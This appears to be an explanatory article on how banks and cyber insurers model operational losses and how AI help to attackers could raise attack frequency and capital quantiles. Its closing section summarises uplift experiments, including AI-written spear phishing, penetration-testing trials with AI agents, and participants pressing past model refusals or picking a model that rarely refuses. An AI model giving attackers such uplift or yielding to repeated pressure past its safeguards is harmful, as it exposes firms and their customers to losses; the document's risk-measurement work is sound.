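# Estimating How Much AI Raises the Frequency of Cyberattacks in Operational Risk and Insurance Models

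## How banks and insurers model losses from attacks

Operational risk is the risk that a firm loses money because its processes, people or systems fail, or because of outside events. Cyberattacks are one source of it, along with rogue trading, clerical errors, lawsuits and floods. Banks have to hold capital (their own funds, which can absorb losses) against operational risk, and insurers that sell cyber policies take on some of the same losses. Both need to estimate future losses, and they usually do this by estimating how often losses occur and how large they are, then combining the two.

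Attackers now use AI systems, and if this makes successful attacks more common, an attack rate estimated from past losses is too low. Determining how far too low it is, and what evidence could be used to correct it, is much harder.

### Frequency, severity and the year's total

The frequency is the number of loss events in a period, usually a year. Nobody knows it in advance, so modellers treat it as a random variable, N, with an expected value λ (lambda). Where the events are attacks, λ is the attack rate: the expected number of loss-causing attacks a year on a firm, a portfolio or a population. The severity, X, is the size of the loss from one event, and it is random too. The year's total is then

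Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where both the number of terms and the size of each term are uncertain. The probability distribution of Z is the annual loss distribution. Bankers call this way of building it the loss distribution approach. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes it as a well-known actuarial technique that also serves to set solvency requirements for insurers.

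The common first choice for the event count N is the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. It suits events that arrive independently at a steady rate. Its variance equals its mean, λ, so a firm that averages ten attacks a year will see between seven and thirteen in about three years out of four. Real attacks often cluster, because one criminal group targets a series of firms in a sector or one software flaw exposes many firms at once. Counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution accounts for this with a second parameter, r, which makes the variance λ + λ²/r. It can arise when λ itself varies randomly from year to year. *Conduct Risk* (Mitic, 2017), a paper by a modeller at Santander UK, mentions it as a frequent alternative to the Poisson.

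For X, modellers need a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large losses account for much of the total. The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, is popular because it is easy to fit. With a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, the largest 1% of losses make up about 37% of the total. Bank losses can be even more concentrated. Mitic has seen sets of losses from mis-selling and similar misconduct in which the largest 5% made up 95% of the total. Shevchenko cites an analysis of 2002 data from many banks in which the fitted tail for some business lines was so heavy that the distribution had no finite mean, which means the average loss would not converge however many losses a bank collected.

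With both distributions in hand, the modeller simulates:

1. Draw a number of events for one year from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw that many loss sizes from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get one simulated annual loss.
4. Repeat, typically 100,000 times or more.
5. Sort the results. Their average estimates the expected annual loss, and the 99,901st of 100,000, counting from the smallest, estimates the 99.9% quantile.

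The 99.9% quantile, also called value at risk at 99.9%, is the annual loss that a firm exceeds in one year out of a thousand. Simulating it adds some error. By Shevchenko's formula, a 95% confidence interval from 100,000 runs extends from the 99,880th smallest loss to the 99,920th, and in a heavy tail those two losses can differ widely.

Suppose a firm expects ten events a year, the median loss is €10,000, and losses are lognormal with the spread given above. The average loss is then about €74,000, and the average year costs about €740,000. The 99.9% quantile of the yearly cost is around €17 million, more than twenty times as much. This last figure uses an approximation from Shevchenko and Peters (2013), *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*. When the tail is heavy, the total loss in a one-in-a-thousand year is about the size of a single loss that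 only one event in 10,000 exceeds, which at ten events a year means one event in a thousand years. Most of the cost of such a year therefore comes from one very large loss, while the cost of an average year depends on all the events.

### What Basel II asked of banks' own models

Much of the public information about these models exists because of bank regulation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, writes capital standards that its members turn into national rules. *Operational Risk Capital*, a post on the blog bankregblog, traces how these standards came to cover operational risk. The first accord, in 1988, had no explicit capital charge for it. Basel II, which the Committee completed in June 2004, introduced one and offered three ways to compute it. Two based the charge on simple percentages of a bank's gross income. The third, the Advanced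 Measurement Approaches, let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. American regulators required their largest banks to use this approach.

The model had to produce the 99.9% quantile of losses over one year, and banks had to be able to map their losses to a grid of eight business lines (such as retail banking, trading and payments) and seven event types. Each of the 56 cells could have its own frequency and severity.

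The standard categories for banks' operational losses do not include one for cyberattacks. The closest is "external fraud", which covers theft, forgery and systems security, including hacking damage and stolen information. But the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, also lists account takeover under "internal fraud", breaches of privacy under "clients, products and business practices", and outages under "business disruption". (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the base on which regulators set capital ratios.) A single break-in could plausibly cause losses in several of these categories, so anyone estimating the attack rate from bank data has to piece it together from records across them.

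Capital estimates also depend on how losses are grouped into events. Basel rules require banks to group losses by the event that caused them. Mitic modelled about 190,000 customer compensation payments individually and got a capital figure of roughly £260 million. Grouping the same payments into 30 originating events raised the figure to nearly £3,700 million. Similarly, a phishing campaign that empties a thousand accounts could be counted as one event or a thousand.

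Shevchenko and Peters reproduce figures that 23 US banks reported to regulators in 2004, covering about 18,400 losses of $10,000 or more in an average year. External fraud accounted for 39% of these losses by number and 5.1% by value, or about $62,000 per loss. Failures towards clients and in business practices accounted for 9.2% by number and 79.8% by value, or about $4 million per loss. The data are more than twenty years old and offer little evidence about ransomware, but they show that external fraud losses were common and mostly modest. In such a category, a change in frequency matters in an ordinary year.

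Basel II required four kinds of input. The first was the bank's own loss records, covering at least five years, or three for a bank just starting. Banks usually record only losses above a threshold of about €10,000. If a share F(L) of all losses falls below the threshold L, the database shows events at the rate λ(1 − F(L)) instead of the true rate λ, and a surge in small frauds can go unrecorded. Few banks have had many disastrous losses, so their records also contain little or no data from the tail of the loss distribution.

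External loss data were meant to fill that gap. Vendors compile publicly reported losses above a million dollars, and ORX, a consortium of banks, pools its members' losses above €20,000. Banks differ in size and controls, so one bank's losses cannot be applied directly to another, and the data tend to leave out firms that collapsed.

In scenario analysis, the third input, managers and risk specialists estimate how often a described severe event would occur and what it would cost. Shevchenko considers it very subjective and wants it combined with actual losses. The last input was business environment and internal control factors, which are indicators of how the bank's surroundings and defences are changing. They were meant to make the estimate forward-looking. According to Shevchenko and Peters, banks often account for them by scaling their loss data up or down.

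Every bank needed this mixture because its loss records alone are too few to estimate the 99.9% quantile. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that, with the lognormal above, estimating the 99.9% quantile of a single loss to within 10% takes about 141,000 observed losses. With 1,000 observations, the uncertainty is larger than the quantile itself. For the annual total at ten events a year, the requirement rises to about a million losses, or 100,000 years of data. Modellers therefore fit a curve to the losses they have and extrapolate far beyond them.

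### Why the Basel Committee dropped internal models

Extrapolating beyond the observed losses was the weak point, because several curves may fit those losses about equally well but give very different estimates of the tail. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, describe the resulting instability. When a bank refits its models each year, a different family of severity curves is selected as the best fit in some cell, and that cell's share of capital jumps although little has happened in the business. They attribute the instability mainly to severity and say that loss frequencies tend to follow predictable patterns.

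The Basel Committee had expected banks' internal models of operational risk to converge on a best method over time, but they did not. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) argued for withdrawing the models because they were inherently complex, banks' methods varied so widely that nobody could compare the results, and confidence in capital ratios had suffered. The Committee also thought that some banks had ended up with too little capital. The final standard of December 2017 removed internal models from the minimum capital requirement.

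The replacement needs no simulation:

Operational risk capital = BIC × ILM

The business indicator component (BIC) is calculated from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on its interest, fee and trading income and its expenses, mostly as three-year averages. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%, then adds the results. An indicator of €35 billion gives a component of €5.37 billion.

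ILM is the internal loss multiplier, where the bank's history comes in:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Here LC, the loss component, is fifteen times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The multiplier is one when LC equals BIC, which for the bank above happens at average losses of €358 million a year. If its average losses were double that, the multiplier would be about 1.24 and its capital would rise by 24%. With no losses, the multiplier would be about 0.54. For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is one unless the national supervisor decides otherwise.

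National supervisors may also set the multiplier to one for every bank, and many have. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia (since January 2023), the European Union (since January 2025) and the United Kingdom (from January 2027) among those that leave out loss history. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count it. India has issued rules that count it but has set no starting date, and South Africa has consulted on counting it. EU banks therefore calculate their operational risk requirement from the business indicator alone, though they must still collect loss data.

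The UK regulator's reasons for leaving loss history out of the capital formula, which ORX summarises, apply directly to attacks. The multiplier based on past losses raises capital more slowly than losses grow, rare and very large events are poor predictors of other rare events, and losses near the start of a ten-year window may describe a business that no longer exists. Travis Hill, now chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, made a broader objection to the 2023 US proposal, which included the multiplier. In a remark quoted in *Does Basel’s op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*, he suspected that the proposal overstated "our ability to understand and predict operational risk". However, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope tested the 2016 draft of the formula in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal* and concluded that it did not respond appropriately when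 a bank's risk profile changed. That draft used loss history, so a version without it has even less information about such changes.

The United States is the last large jurisdiction where the old models still count towards minimum capital. Its largest and most international banks compute two sets of capital ratios, one of them from internal models. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve's staff asked its Board to publish a proposal that would abolish the set based on internal models, arguing that the models added burden without matching benefits (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). Under the proposal, a bank would multiply its business indicator component by 12.5 to get its operational risk-weighted assets, with no loss multiplier (Holland & Knight, 2026). Because banks must hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of 12.5 is one, the minimum capital for operational risk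 would equal the component itself. The proposal set no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Board to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

### Where the models survive

Banks still have reasons to model frequency and severity. They decide internally how much capital each business should carry, and Shevchenko and Peters note that some use quantiles of 99.95% to 99.98% for this, higher than regulators ever required. Hadley and colleagues expect the modelling to continue because the losses are so large. By one count they cite, banks paid 219 billion dollars in settlements between 2009 and August 2016. Supervisors also look beyond the formula. In the UK, they add bank-specific requirements, known as Pillar 2A, to the minimum, and the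 regulator prefers these for large loss histories because they are more flexible.

The Federal Reserve also projects operational losses in its stress tests, which estimate each large bank's losses in a severe recession. According to bankregblog, it has based these projections mainly on the bank's total assets and its past losses by type of event. The projections overlap with the proposed capital charge. Aiken and colleagues expected lower projected losses in the stress test to roughly offset the new charge, while the trade group Financial Services Forum (2026) and its allies asked for a flat 12% coefficient on the business indicator to reduce the overlap further. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its changes to the stress test on 30 September.

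Cyber insurers use the same two quantities, but first to estimate average claims and set a price. An insurer calculates frequency by dividing its number of claims by its exposure, the amount at risk, such as policies in force for a year. If 20,000 policies produce 300 claims in a year, the frequency is 1.5 claims per hundred policy-years. At an average payout of €150,000, each policy costs €2,250 in expected claims, and the insurer adds a margin for expenses, profit and bad years. An error in the frequency causes a proportional error in expected claims, which carries into the price.

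Policy limits cap the cost of any one claim, so a single enormous loss is less of a concern for an insurer than for a bank. The main danger for an insurer is accumulation, in which a single cause, such as a flaw in software that thousands of its customers run, produces many losses at once. The simple simulation above does not capture this if it draws each policyholder's losses independently.

### Where AI assistance to attackers would enter

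Help from AI could change the number of attacks in the sum for Z, the size of each loss, or how often attacks occur together. The most direct effect is on frequency. Uplift is researchers' term for how much AI improves an attacker's results compared with working without it. A loss model needs a narrower quantity, the frequency multiplier m, which is the attack rate with AI divided by the attack rate without it. AI can raise m by letting criminals launch more attacks (volume uplift) or by making each attack more likely to succeed (efficacy uplift). In either case, the modeller replaces λ with mλ and runs the simulation again.

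The capital formula has almost no place for m. Where supervisors set the loss multiplier to one, a rise in attacks can affect a bank's capital requirement only through the operational losses counted as expenses in the business indicator, which is a weak signal at best. The proposed US rule, quoted in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, describes the indicator as a proxy for "business volume", which can stay the same while criminals get better tools.

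An internal model has a place for m, the factor by which AI raises attack frequency, but the fitting procedure doesn't supply its value. Hadley and colleagues, for simplicity, assume that the yearly frequency has no trend, an assumption that AI assistance would break. A bank's own counts would be slow to show the change. At an average of ten attacks a year, fourteen or more occur about once in seven years by chance alone, so a true rise of 40% could easily be mistaken for chance. The modeller would have to set m by judgement, through a scenario or through the business environment factors. Banks have started on this but not settled it. Osborn (2026), in *Op Risk Benchmarking*, a Risk.net study published in June, found them racing to fit AI into their operational risk frameworks, with "collective unease". The value of m has to come from outside the bank's own loss records, which leaves open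 what evidence can supply it.

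## What a higher attack rate does to the loss distribution

Even if we knew m, its effect would depend on which part of the annual loss distribution we measure. If attacks become 40% more frequent and nothing else changes, the average annual loss rises by 40%. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss, which capital models try to cover, may rise by only about 20%, or by well over 40% if the severity tail is heavy enough.

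### What the attack rate consists of

The attack rate on a firm can be written as a product:

λ = K × n × p

The expected number of losses a year is K × n × p, where K is the number of attackers who might go after the firm, n is the number of attempts each makes on it in a year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and causes a loss. The rate in the firm's own records is lower, K × n × p × (1 − F(L)), because they leave out the share F(L) of losses below the recording threshold L.

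*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack using nearly the same parts: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage done. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard vocabulary for security risk, splits attempts further into how often attackers come into contact with a firm's systems and how likely they are to act after contact. For a human attacker, that likelihood depends on the expected gain, the expected effort and the risk of getting caught.

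AI could change every term. If it reduces the effort an attack takes, people who lacked the skill or patience may take up crime, which raises K, and existing criminals can automate their work, which raises n. If it makes each attempt more effective, p rises. Murray and colleagues found that all of these contributed to the added risk in their models and none was dominant, although they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

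Unlike the other terms, the chance of success, p, cannot exceed 1. If an attack already works half the time, its success rate can at most double, whereas the number of attempts can grow tenfold. When p is small, though, it can rise quickly. Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each of five steps by 1.1, p rises by 61%.

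Volume uplift is the change in K × n, efficacy uplift is the change in p, and m is the two multiplied together. Measuring only one of them is risky because they can move in opposite directions. A criminal who uses AI to send three times as many messages, each half as likely to work, has an m of 1.5. Defenders also affect p. The Open Group defines a firm's vulnerability as the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the firm's controls, so a bank that improves its controls while criminals improve their tools may see little change in its losses.

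The recording threshold can also distort m. The recorded rate will rise by less than the true rate if AI mostly produces small frauds, and by more if AI leads to larger losses.

### Why the count of losses stays Poisson

A firm with ten losses a year might face 10,000 attempts, of which one in a thousand succeeds. Suppose the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. To find the chance of exactly k losses, add up the ways in which j attempts could have produced them:

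P(N = k) = Σ [e^(−Λ) Λʲ / j!] × [j! / (k!(j − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)^(j−k), over all j ≥ k

The two j! cancel. The terms in k come out of the sum, and what remains inside adds up to e^(Λ(1−p)). The result is

P(N = k) = e^(−pΛ) (pΛ)ᵏ / k!

which is again a Poisson distribution, with mean pΛ. Shevchenko uses the same property for the recording threshold: if all losses are Poisson, so are the recorded ones.

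This is why the modeller can keep the Poisson distribution when replacing λ with mλ. It also means a firm can't tell volume uplift from efficacy uplift by counting its losses. Doubling the number of attempts and doubling each attempt's chance of success both give a Poisson count with a mean of 20. To separate them, the firm would need records of failed attempts.

The argument assumes that successful attacks are independent. If a criminal finds one weakness and exploits it five times in a month, the successes cluster and the yearly count is overdispersed. A larger λ does not capture this clustering or the accumulation of losses across firms, and the latter belongs in scenario analysis.

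### How one loss comes to dominate the worst years

The previous section used the fact that the total loss in a one-in-a-thousand year is about the size of a single, very rare loss. *Operational VaR* (Böcker and Klüppelberg) derives this for subexponential severity distributions, a class that includes the lognormal and the Pareto. When losses from such a distribution add up to an enormous total, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. The derivation takes three steps.

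For a fixed number of losses n, the chance that their sum exceeds a very large amount x is close to the chance that the largest of them does, which is about n times the chance that any one does:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n × P(X > x)

The number of losses is random, so n gives way to its average, λ:

P(Z > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

The 99.9% quantile is the x at which the left side equals 0.001. Solving for it gives the single-loss approximation:

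99.9% quantile ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ)

Here F⁻¹(q) is the loss size that a share q of single losses do not exceed.

In the second step, the chance of a year worse than x is proportional to λ. If AI assistance doubles λ (m = 2), a loss that the firm expected to exceed once in a thousand years becomes one that it expects to exceed about once in 500. To set capital, the firm instead keeps the probability at one in a thousand and calculates how much larger the loss has become, which depends on how quickly the severity tail thins out.

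### A firm with ten losses a year

Suppose a firm expects ten losses a year, with lognormal severities, a median loss of $100,000 and a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. This is the earlier example with losses ten times as large, in dollars. The average loss is $100,000 × e², or about $739,000, so the firm loses an average of about $7.4 million a year.

The probability 0.001/λ is one in 10,000. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.719 standard deviations with that probability, so the approximate quantile is $100,000 × e^(2 × 3.719), or $170 million. When m is 1.4, the probability falls to one in 14,000 and the number of standard deviations rises to 3.803. When m is 2, they are one in 20,000 and 3.891. These small increases add large dollar amounts to the quantile because the formula exponentiates them. The value 1.4 is illustrative, and experiments on AI-assisted attackers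 can supply values of this kind.

| Frequency multiplier m | Losses a year | Average annual loss | 99.9% quantile, single-loss approximation | The same, plus the average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $7.4m | $170m | $177m |
| 1.4 | 14 | $10.3m | $201m | $211m |
| 2 | 20 | $14.8m | $240m | $254m |

The average annual loss rises in proportion to m, by 40% and 100%. The approximate quantile rises by 18% and 41%. For this firm, the quantile grows roughly with the square root of the attack rate, so attacks would have to become about four times as frequent to double it.

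The last column uses a refinement from *Operational VAR Meaningful Means* (Böcker and Sprittulla, 2006). It adds the firm's average annual loss, λ times the mean severity, because a year with one huge loss also has ordinary losses. This makes the approximation much more accurate. For ten losses a year, *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) gives an exact answer of 1,779.1 times the median, or $177.9 million here. A simulation of ten million years in the same paper gave 1,777 times the median, with a standard error of 9. Compared with the exact answer, the simple formula is about 4.5% too low and the refined one about 0.3% too low.

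The paper has no results for 14 or 20 losses a year, but at 100 a year the refined formula's estimate is still less than 1% too low, so the $211 million and $254 million estimates are probably about as accurate.

A higher attack rate raises less extreme quantiles by a larger percentage. Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, uses the 99.5% quantile, the loss exceeded in one year out of 200 (Opdyke, 2016, *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*). By the refined formula, doubling the firm's attack rate raises that quantile by about 50%, compared with 43% for the 99.9% quantile.

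### Where the approximation fails

The single-loss formula is exact only in the limit, as the probability of exceeding the quantile goes to zero. When that probability is one in a thousand, the formula can be inaccurate, and more attacks make it less accurate because it leaves out the ordinary losses, which add up. Compared with the exact values in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, it is too low by less than 1% at one loss every ten years, by 4.5% at ten losses a year and by 36% at a thousand. A bank that used it for frequent card fraud would badly underestimate the quantile, while the refined version is off by only about 1.5% even at a thousand losses a year.

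The simple formula also works only when losses have a heavy tail. With a log standard deviation of 1 and 100 losses a year, it puts the total for a one-in-a-thousand year at about 71 times the median loss, but the average year costs 165 times the median loss. With light-tailed losses like these, the annual total comes from many moderate losses, so the modeller should simulate it instead.

The refinement adds the mean severity, which can be enormous or infinite for some distributions. Opdyke shows that the corrected formula diverges as the tail approaches the point where the mean becomes infinite. In one of his examples near that point, it gave $40 billion when the true quantile was about $23 million. He proposes interpolating across the range around that point, and tested this on twelve severity distributions against a billion simulated years each. Interpolation gave an average error of 0.23%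 at the 99.9% quantile, while the uninterpolated formula was typically off by about 10%, and in the worst case by a factor of more than a thousand.

Both formulas also assume that the losses are independent of one another and of the number of losses, which may not hold if AI changes frequency and severity together.

### Heavier tails

The lognormal tail thins out faster and faster as losses grow. A Pareto tail doesn't. Its chance of exceeding x is

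P(X > x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−a)

where θ sets the scale and a, the tail exponent, sets how heavy the tail is. Smaller values of a mean heavier tails. For large x, doubling the loss always divides the probability by 2ᵃ. Putting this into the single-loss approximation gives

99.9% quantile ≈ θ × (1000λ)^(1/a)

so multiplying λ by m multiplies the quantile by m^(1/a). Böcker and Klüppelberg derive the same rule for time: over t years the quantile grows as t^(1/a). To the formula, a year with twice the attacks looks like two ordinary years.

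Suppose the same firm has ten losses a year with a median of $100,000, but Pareto severities. The single-loss approximation gives:

| Tail exponent a | Average annual loss at m = 1 | Quantile at m = 1 | Quantile at m = 1.4 | Quantile at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.4m | $79m | $99m | $125m |
| 1 | infinite | $1.0bn | $1.4bn | $2.0bn |
| 0.8 | infinite | $7.3bn | $11.0bn | $17.3bn |

At a = 1.5, doubling the attack rate raises the quantile by 59%. The quantile is lower than the lognormal firm's because the two distributions share only their median. At a = 1 the quantile rises in proportion to the attack rate, and below 1 it rises faster, because more draws give more chances of a loss far larger than all the others. When a is 1 or less, the mean annual loss does not exist, so it is meaningless to say that the average year costs m times as much.

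The exact results in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* show the same contrast over a much wider range of loss frequencies. Going from ten losses a year to a thousand multiplies the quantile by about 12 with the lognormal and by about 100 with a Pareto tail at a = 1.

Which case applies to attacks is uncertain. Böcker and Klüppelberg cite Marco Moscadelli's fits to losses that the Basel Committee collected for 2001. The fits imply values of a from about 0.7 to 1.7, so doubling the number of attacks would raise the quantile by about 170% at the low end of that range and 50% at the high end. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) summarises evidence that single banks' losses have a finite mean but an infinite variance, which puts a between 1 and 2. If so, a single bank's quantile would grow by a factor between the square root of m and m. Pooled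 data from many banks may not even have a finite mean, perhaps partly because the banks differ greatly in size. But the data are old and cover all kinds of operational loss, so they are weak evidence about the tail for attacks in particular.

Data on losses from attacks alone also leave the loss distribution uncertain. A researcher at the EU's securities regulator applied different modelling techniques to historical cyber losses at financial firms and got very different estimates, according to the Risk.net article *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds*.

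Losses also have a practical ceiling. A firm whose median loss is $100,000 is unlikely to have $7.3 billion to lose, and an insurer's policy limit caps its share of a loss far below that. Capping each loss makes the mean finite again. Once the quantile for a single loss reaches the cap, more frequent attacks mostly make a capped loss more likely, and the quantile grows much more slowly.

### If m is itself uncertain

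So far m has been a known number. In practice a modeller will have a range for it, and the range widens the distribution of the yearly count. Suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that AI has had no effect (m = 1) and that it has raised the attack rate by 80% (m = 1.8). The average is 1.4, so the firm expects 14 losses. A Poisson count would then have a variance of 14, but the mixed count also carries the doubt about which case is true, and its variance is

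λ × E[m] + λ² × Var(m) = 10 × 1.4 + 100 × 0.16 = 30

Statisticians call this a mixed Poisson distribution. The chance of 25 or more losses in a year rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. When m has a gamma distribution, the mixture is exactly the negative binomial, and its parameter r is the squared ratio of m's mean to its standard deviation, which would be about 12 here. Overdispersion can therefore come from uncertainty about AI as well as from clustered attacks. The two look alike in a single year's count, but evidence gathered over time can reduce only the first, by narrowing the range for m.

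The extra spread hardly affects the 99.9% quantile. The single-loss approximation uses only the expected number of losses, and Böcker and Klüppelberg conclude that overdispersion has no effect on the quantile in the limit. For this firm, the refined formula's result changes by less than 1% when the uncertain m replaces a fixed 1.4. Opdyke also finds that the choice of frequency distribution makes little difference. That result concerns the shape of the distribution around a given mean, so it is not a reason to ignore a change in the mean.

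A modeller who enters the most likely value of m will understate the tail when m has a small chance of being much higher. Suppose the experts think m is probably 1.2 but see a 10% chance that it is 5. Using 1.2 gives a quantile of $186 million, while using the mean of m, 1.58, gives $213 million. The mean is the right input because the chance of a terrible year is proportional to m, so averaging that chance over the possible values of m gives the same result as using the mean.

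The theorem behind the approximation stops applying if the distribution of m has too heavy a tail. It requires very large values of the count N to be so rare that the average of z to the power N is finite for some number z greater than 1. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) states the same condition. Poisson and negative binomial counts meet it, but a count in which m has a lognormal distribution does not, however narrow that distribution is. Capping m at some high value restores the condition, but the modeller then has to justify the cap.

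Uncertainty about m affects an insurer much more than a single firm, because the same m applies to all the insurer's customers. The insurer in the earlier example expects 300 claims from 20,000 policies. At m = 1.4 it expects 420, with a standard deviation of about 20 from Poisson chance alone. If m is equally likely to be 1 or 1.8, the insurer still expects 420 claims, but the standard deviation is about 122. Selling more policies reduces the Poisson variation relative to the total, but not the variation from uncertainty about m.

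### If AI also makes losses larger

Murray and colleagues distinguish a third kind of uplift, target uplift, which is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. Whether this counts as a change in frequency or severity depends on whose losses the model describes. A large bank that small criminals used to leave alone is attacked more often. For an insurer with customers of all sizes, expensive claims make up a larger share of the total, so the severity distribution changes.

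In the simplest case, every loss grows by the same factor, and so does the whole annual loss distribution, including the quantile. If AI makes the firm's losses 40% larger, its approximate quantile rises from $170 million to $238 million, about the same as if attacks had doubled. If attacks also become 40% more frequent, the quantile reaches about $282 million, and the average annual loss is nearly twice its original level.

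A change in the mix of attacks can do more damage than a higher count alone. Suppose that AI lets criminals who used to defraud the firm's customers also reach its central systems, adding one loss a year with a median of $1 million and the same log standard deviation of 2. The number of losses rises by only 10%, but the average annual loss doubles and the approximate quantile triples, to about $510 million.

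The quantile is also sensitive to ordinary errors in the severity curve. Raising the log standard deviation from 2 to 2.2 while keeping the median at $100,000 takes the approximate quantile to $358 million, a far larger increase than a doubling of attacks causes. With five years of the firm's data, about 50 losses, the standard error of that parameter is 0.2. An error of that size therefore changes the 99.9% quantile more than any m up to about 4 does. This fits Hadley and colleagues' view that instability in capital comes mainly from severity. The average annual loss rises by 52% with the higher log standard deviation and by 100% with a doubling of attacks, so m is the larger concern for the average.

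Frequency and severity may also rise together, because if AI helps criminals a great deal, attacks will probably be both more common and more costly. A model that draws frequency and severity independently will then produce too few years in which both are high. Opdyke says the usual assumption of independence is widely acknowledged to be unrealistic, and cites work by Stahl in which dropping it could change the estimated quantile greatly. A modeller can allow for this by drawing m and a severity factor jointly at the start of each simulated year.

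## Experiments that measure what AI adds to an attacker

The most direct way to estimate what AI adds to an attacker is to give people a hacking task and let a randomly chosen half use AI. The ratio of the two groups' success rates estimates efficacy uplift, and the ratio of their working times is a rough guide to volume uplift. Researchers also have AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, attack simulated networks without human help. Both kinds of experiment measure performance on hacking tasks. Converting that performance into the frequency multiplier m, which a loss model needs, takes several assumptions, and some of them can change the estimate more than the experimental results do.

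### Two experiments from 2024

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked the link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails written by human experts and emails that AI wrote and personalised without help each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had lightly edited got 56%.

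With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%. But the choice of comparison matters more than the sample size. The AI's emails were 4.5 times as effective as the generic ones but no more effective than the experts'. A criminal who used to send generic spam gets the large improvement, while a skilled fraudster gets the same clicks for less work. Efficacy uplift therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without AI, which an experimenter has to decide in advance.

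Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested the hacking skills of 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each volunteer first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet to help, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model, even though the first challenge had given them practice.

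### Trials with people in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND to find out whether newer models would help less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Half the participants could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours for three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges from first access to a finished operation.

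Most of the differences in completion were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically skilled participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

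The trial's result is weak evidence that uplift is small, because the trial could have missed a large effect. If there were as many novices as technical participants, each comparison was between two groups of about 39 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 25 to 30 percentage points. The result is also hard to use in a loss model, which needs a ratio rather than a difference in percentage points. An 18-point gain is a ratio of 2.8 if 10% of the control group finished, but 1.4 if 50% did.

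Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI may mostly add new attackers instead of speeding up existing ones. Safeguards led the models to refuse at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer.

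A more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone had eight hours on a copy of the same network. The AI was a coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model that the researchers chose partly because it rarely refuses security work.

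| Outcome over eight hours | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified weaknesses per person (mean) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| High or critical weaknesses per person (mean) | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| People who broke into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |

The person with AI found more weaknesses in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance, but the best individual score came from someone working without AI. The break-ins matter most to a modeller, since reaching a company's internal systems is closer to causing a loss than finding a flaw on its outer edge. The break-in ratio of 4.3 is also the least precise of the three, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 13 if the groups are treated as independent.

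Several differences could explain why Yu and colleagues found so much more uplift than Aguirre and colleagues did. Yu's participants were more skilled, and their AI could act on the network itself, whereas the RAND participants mostly had to carry out a chatbot's advice. Yu's study also gave credit for partial progress, so its results did not cluster at zero like those on RAND's harder chains.

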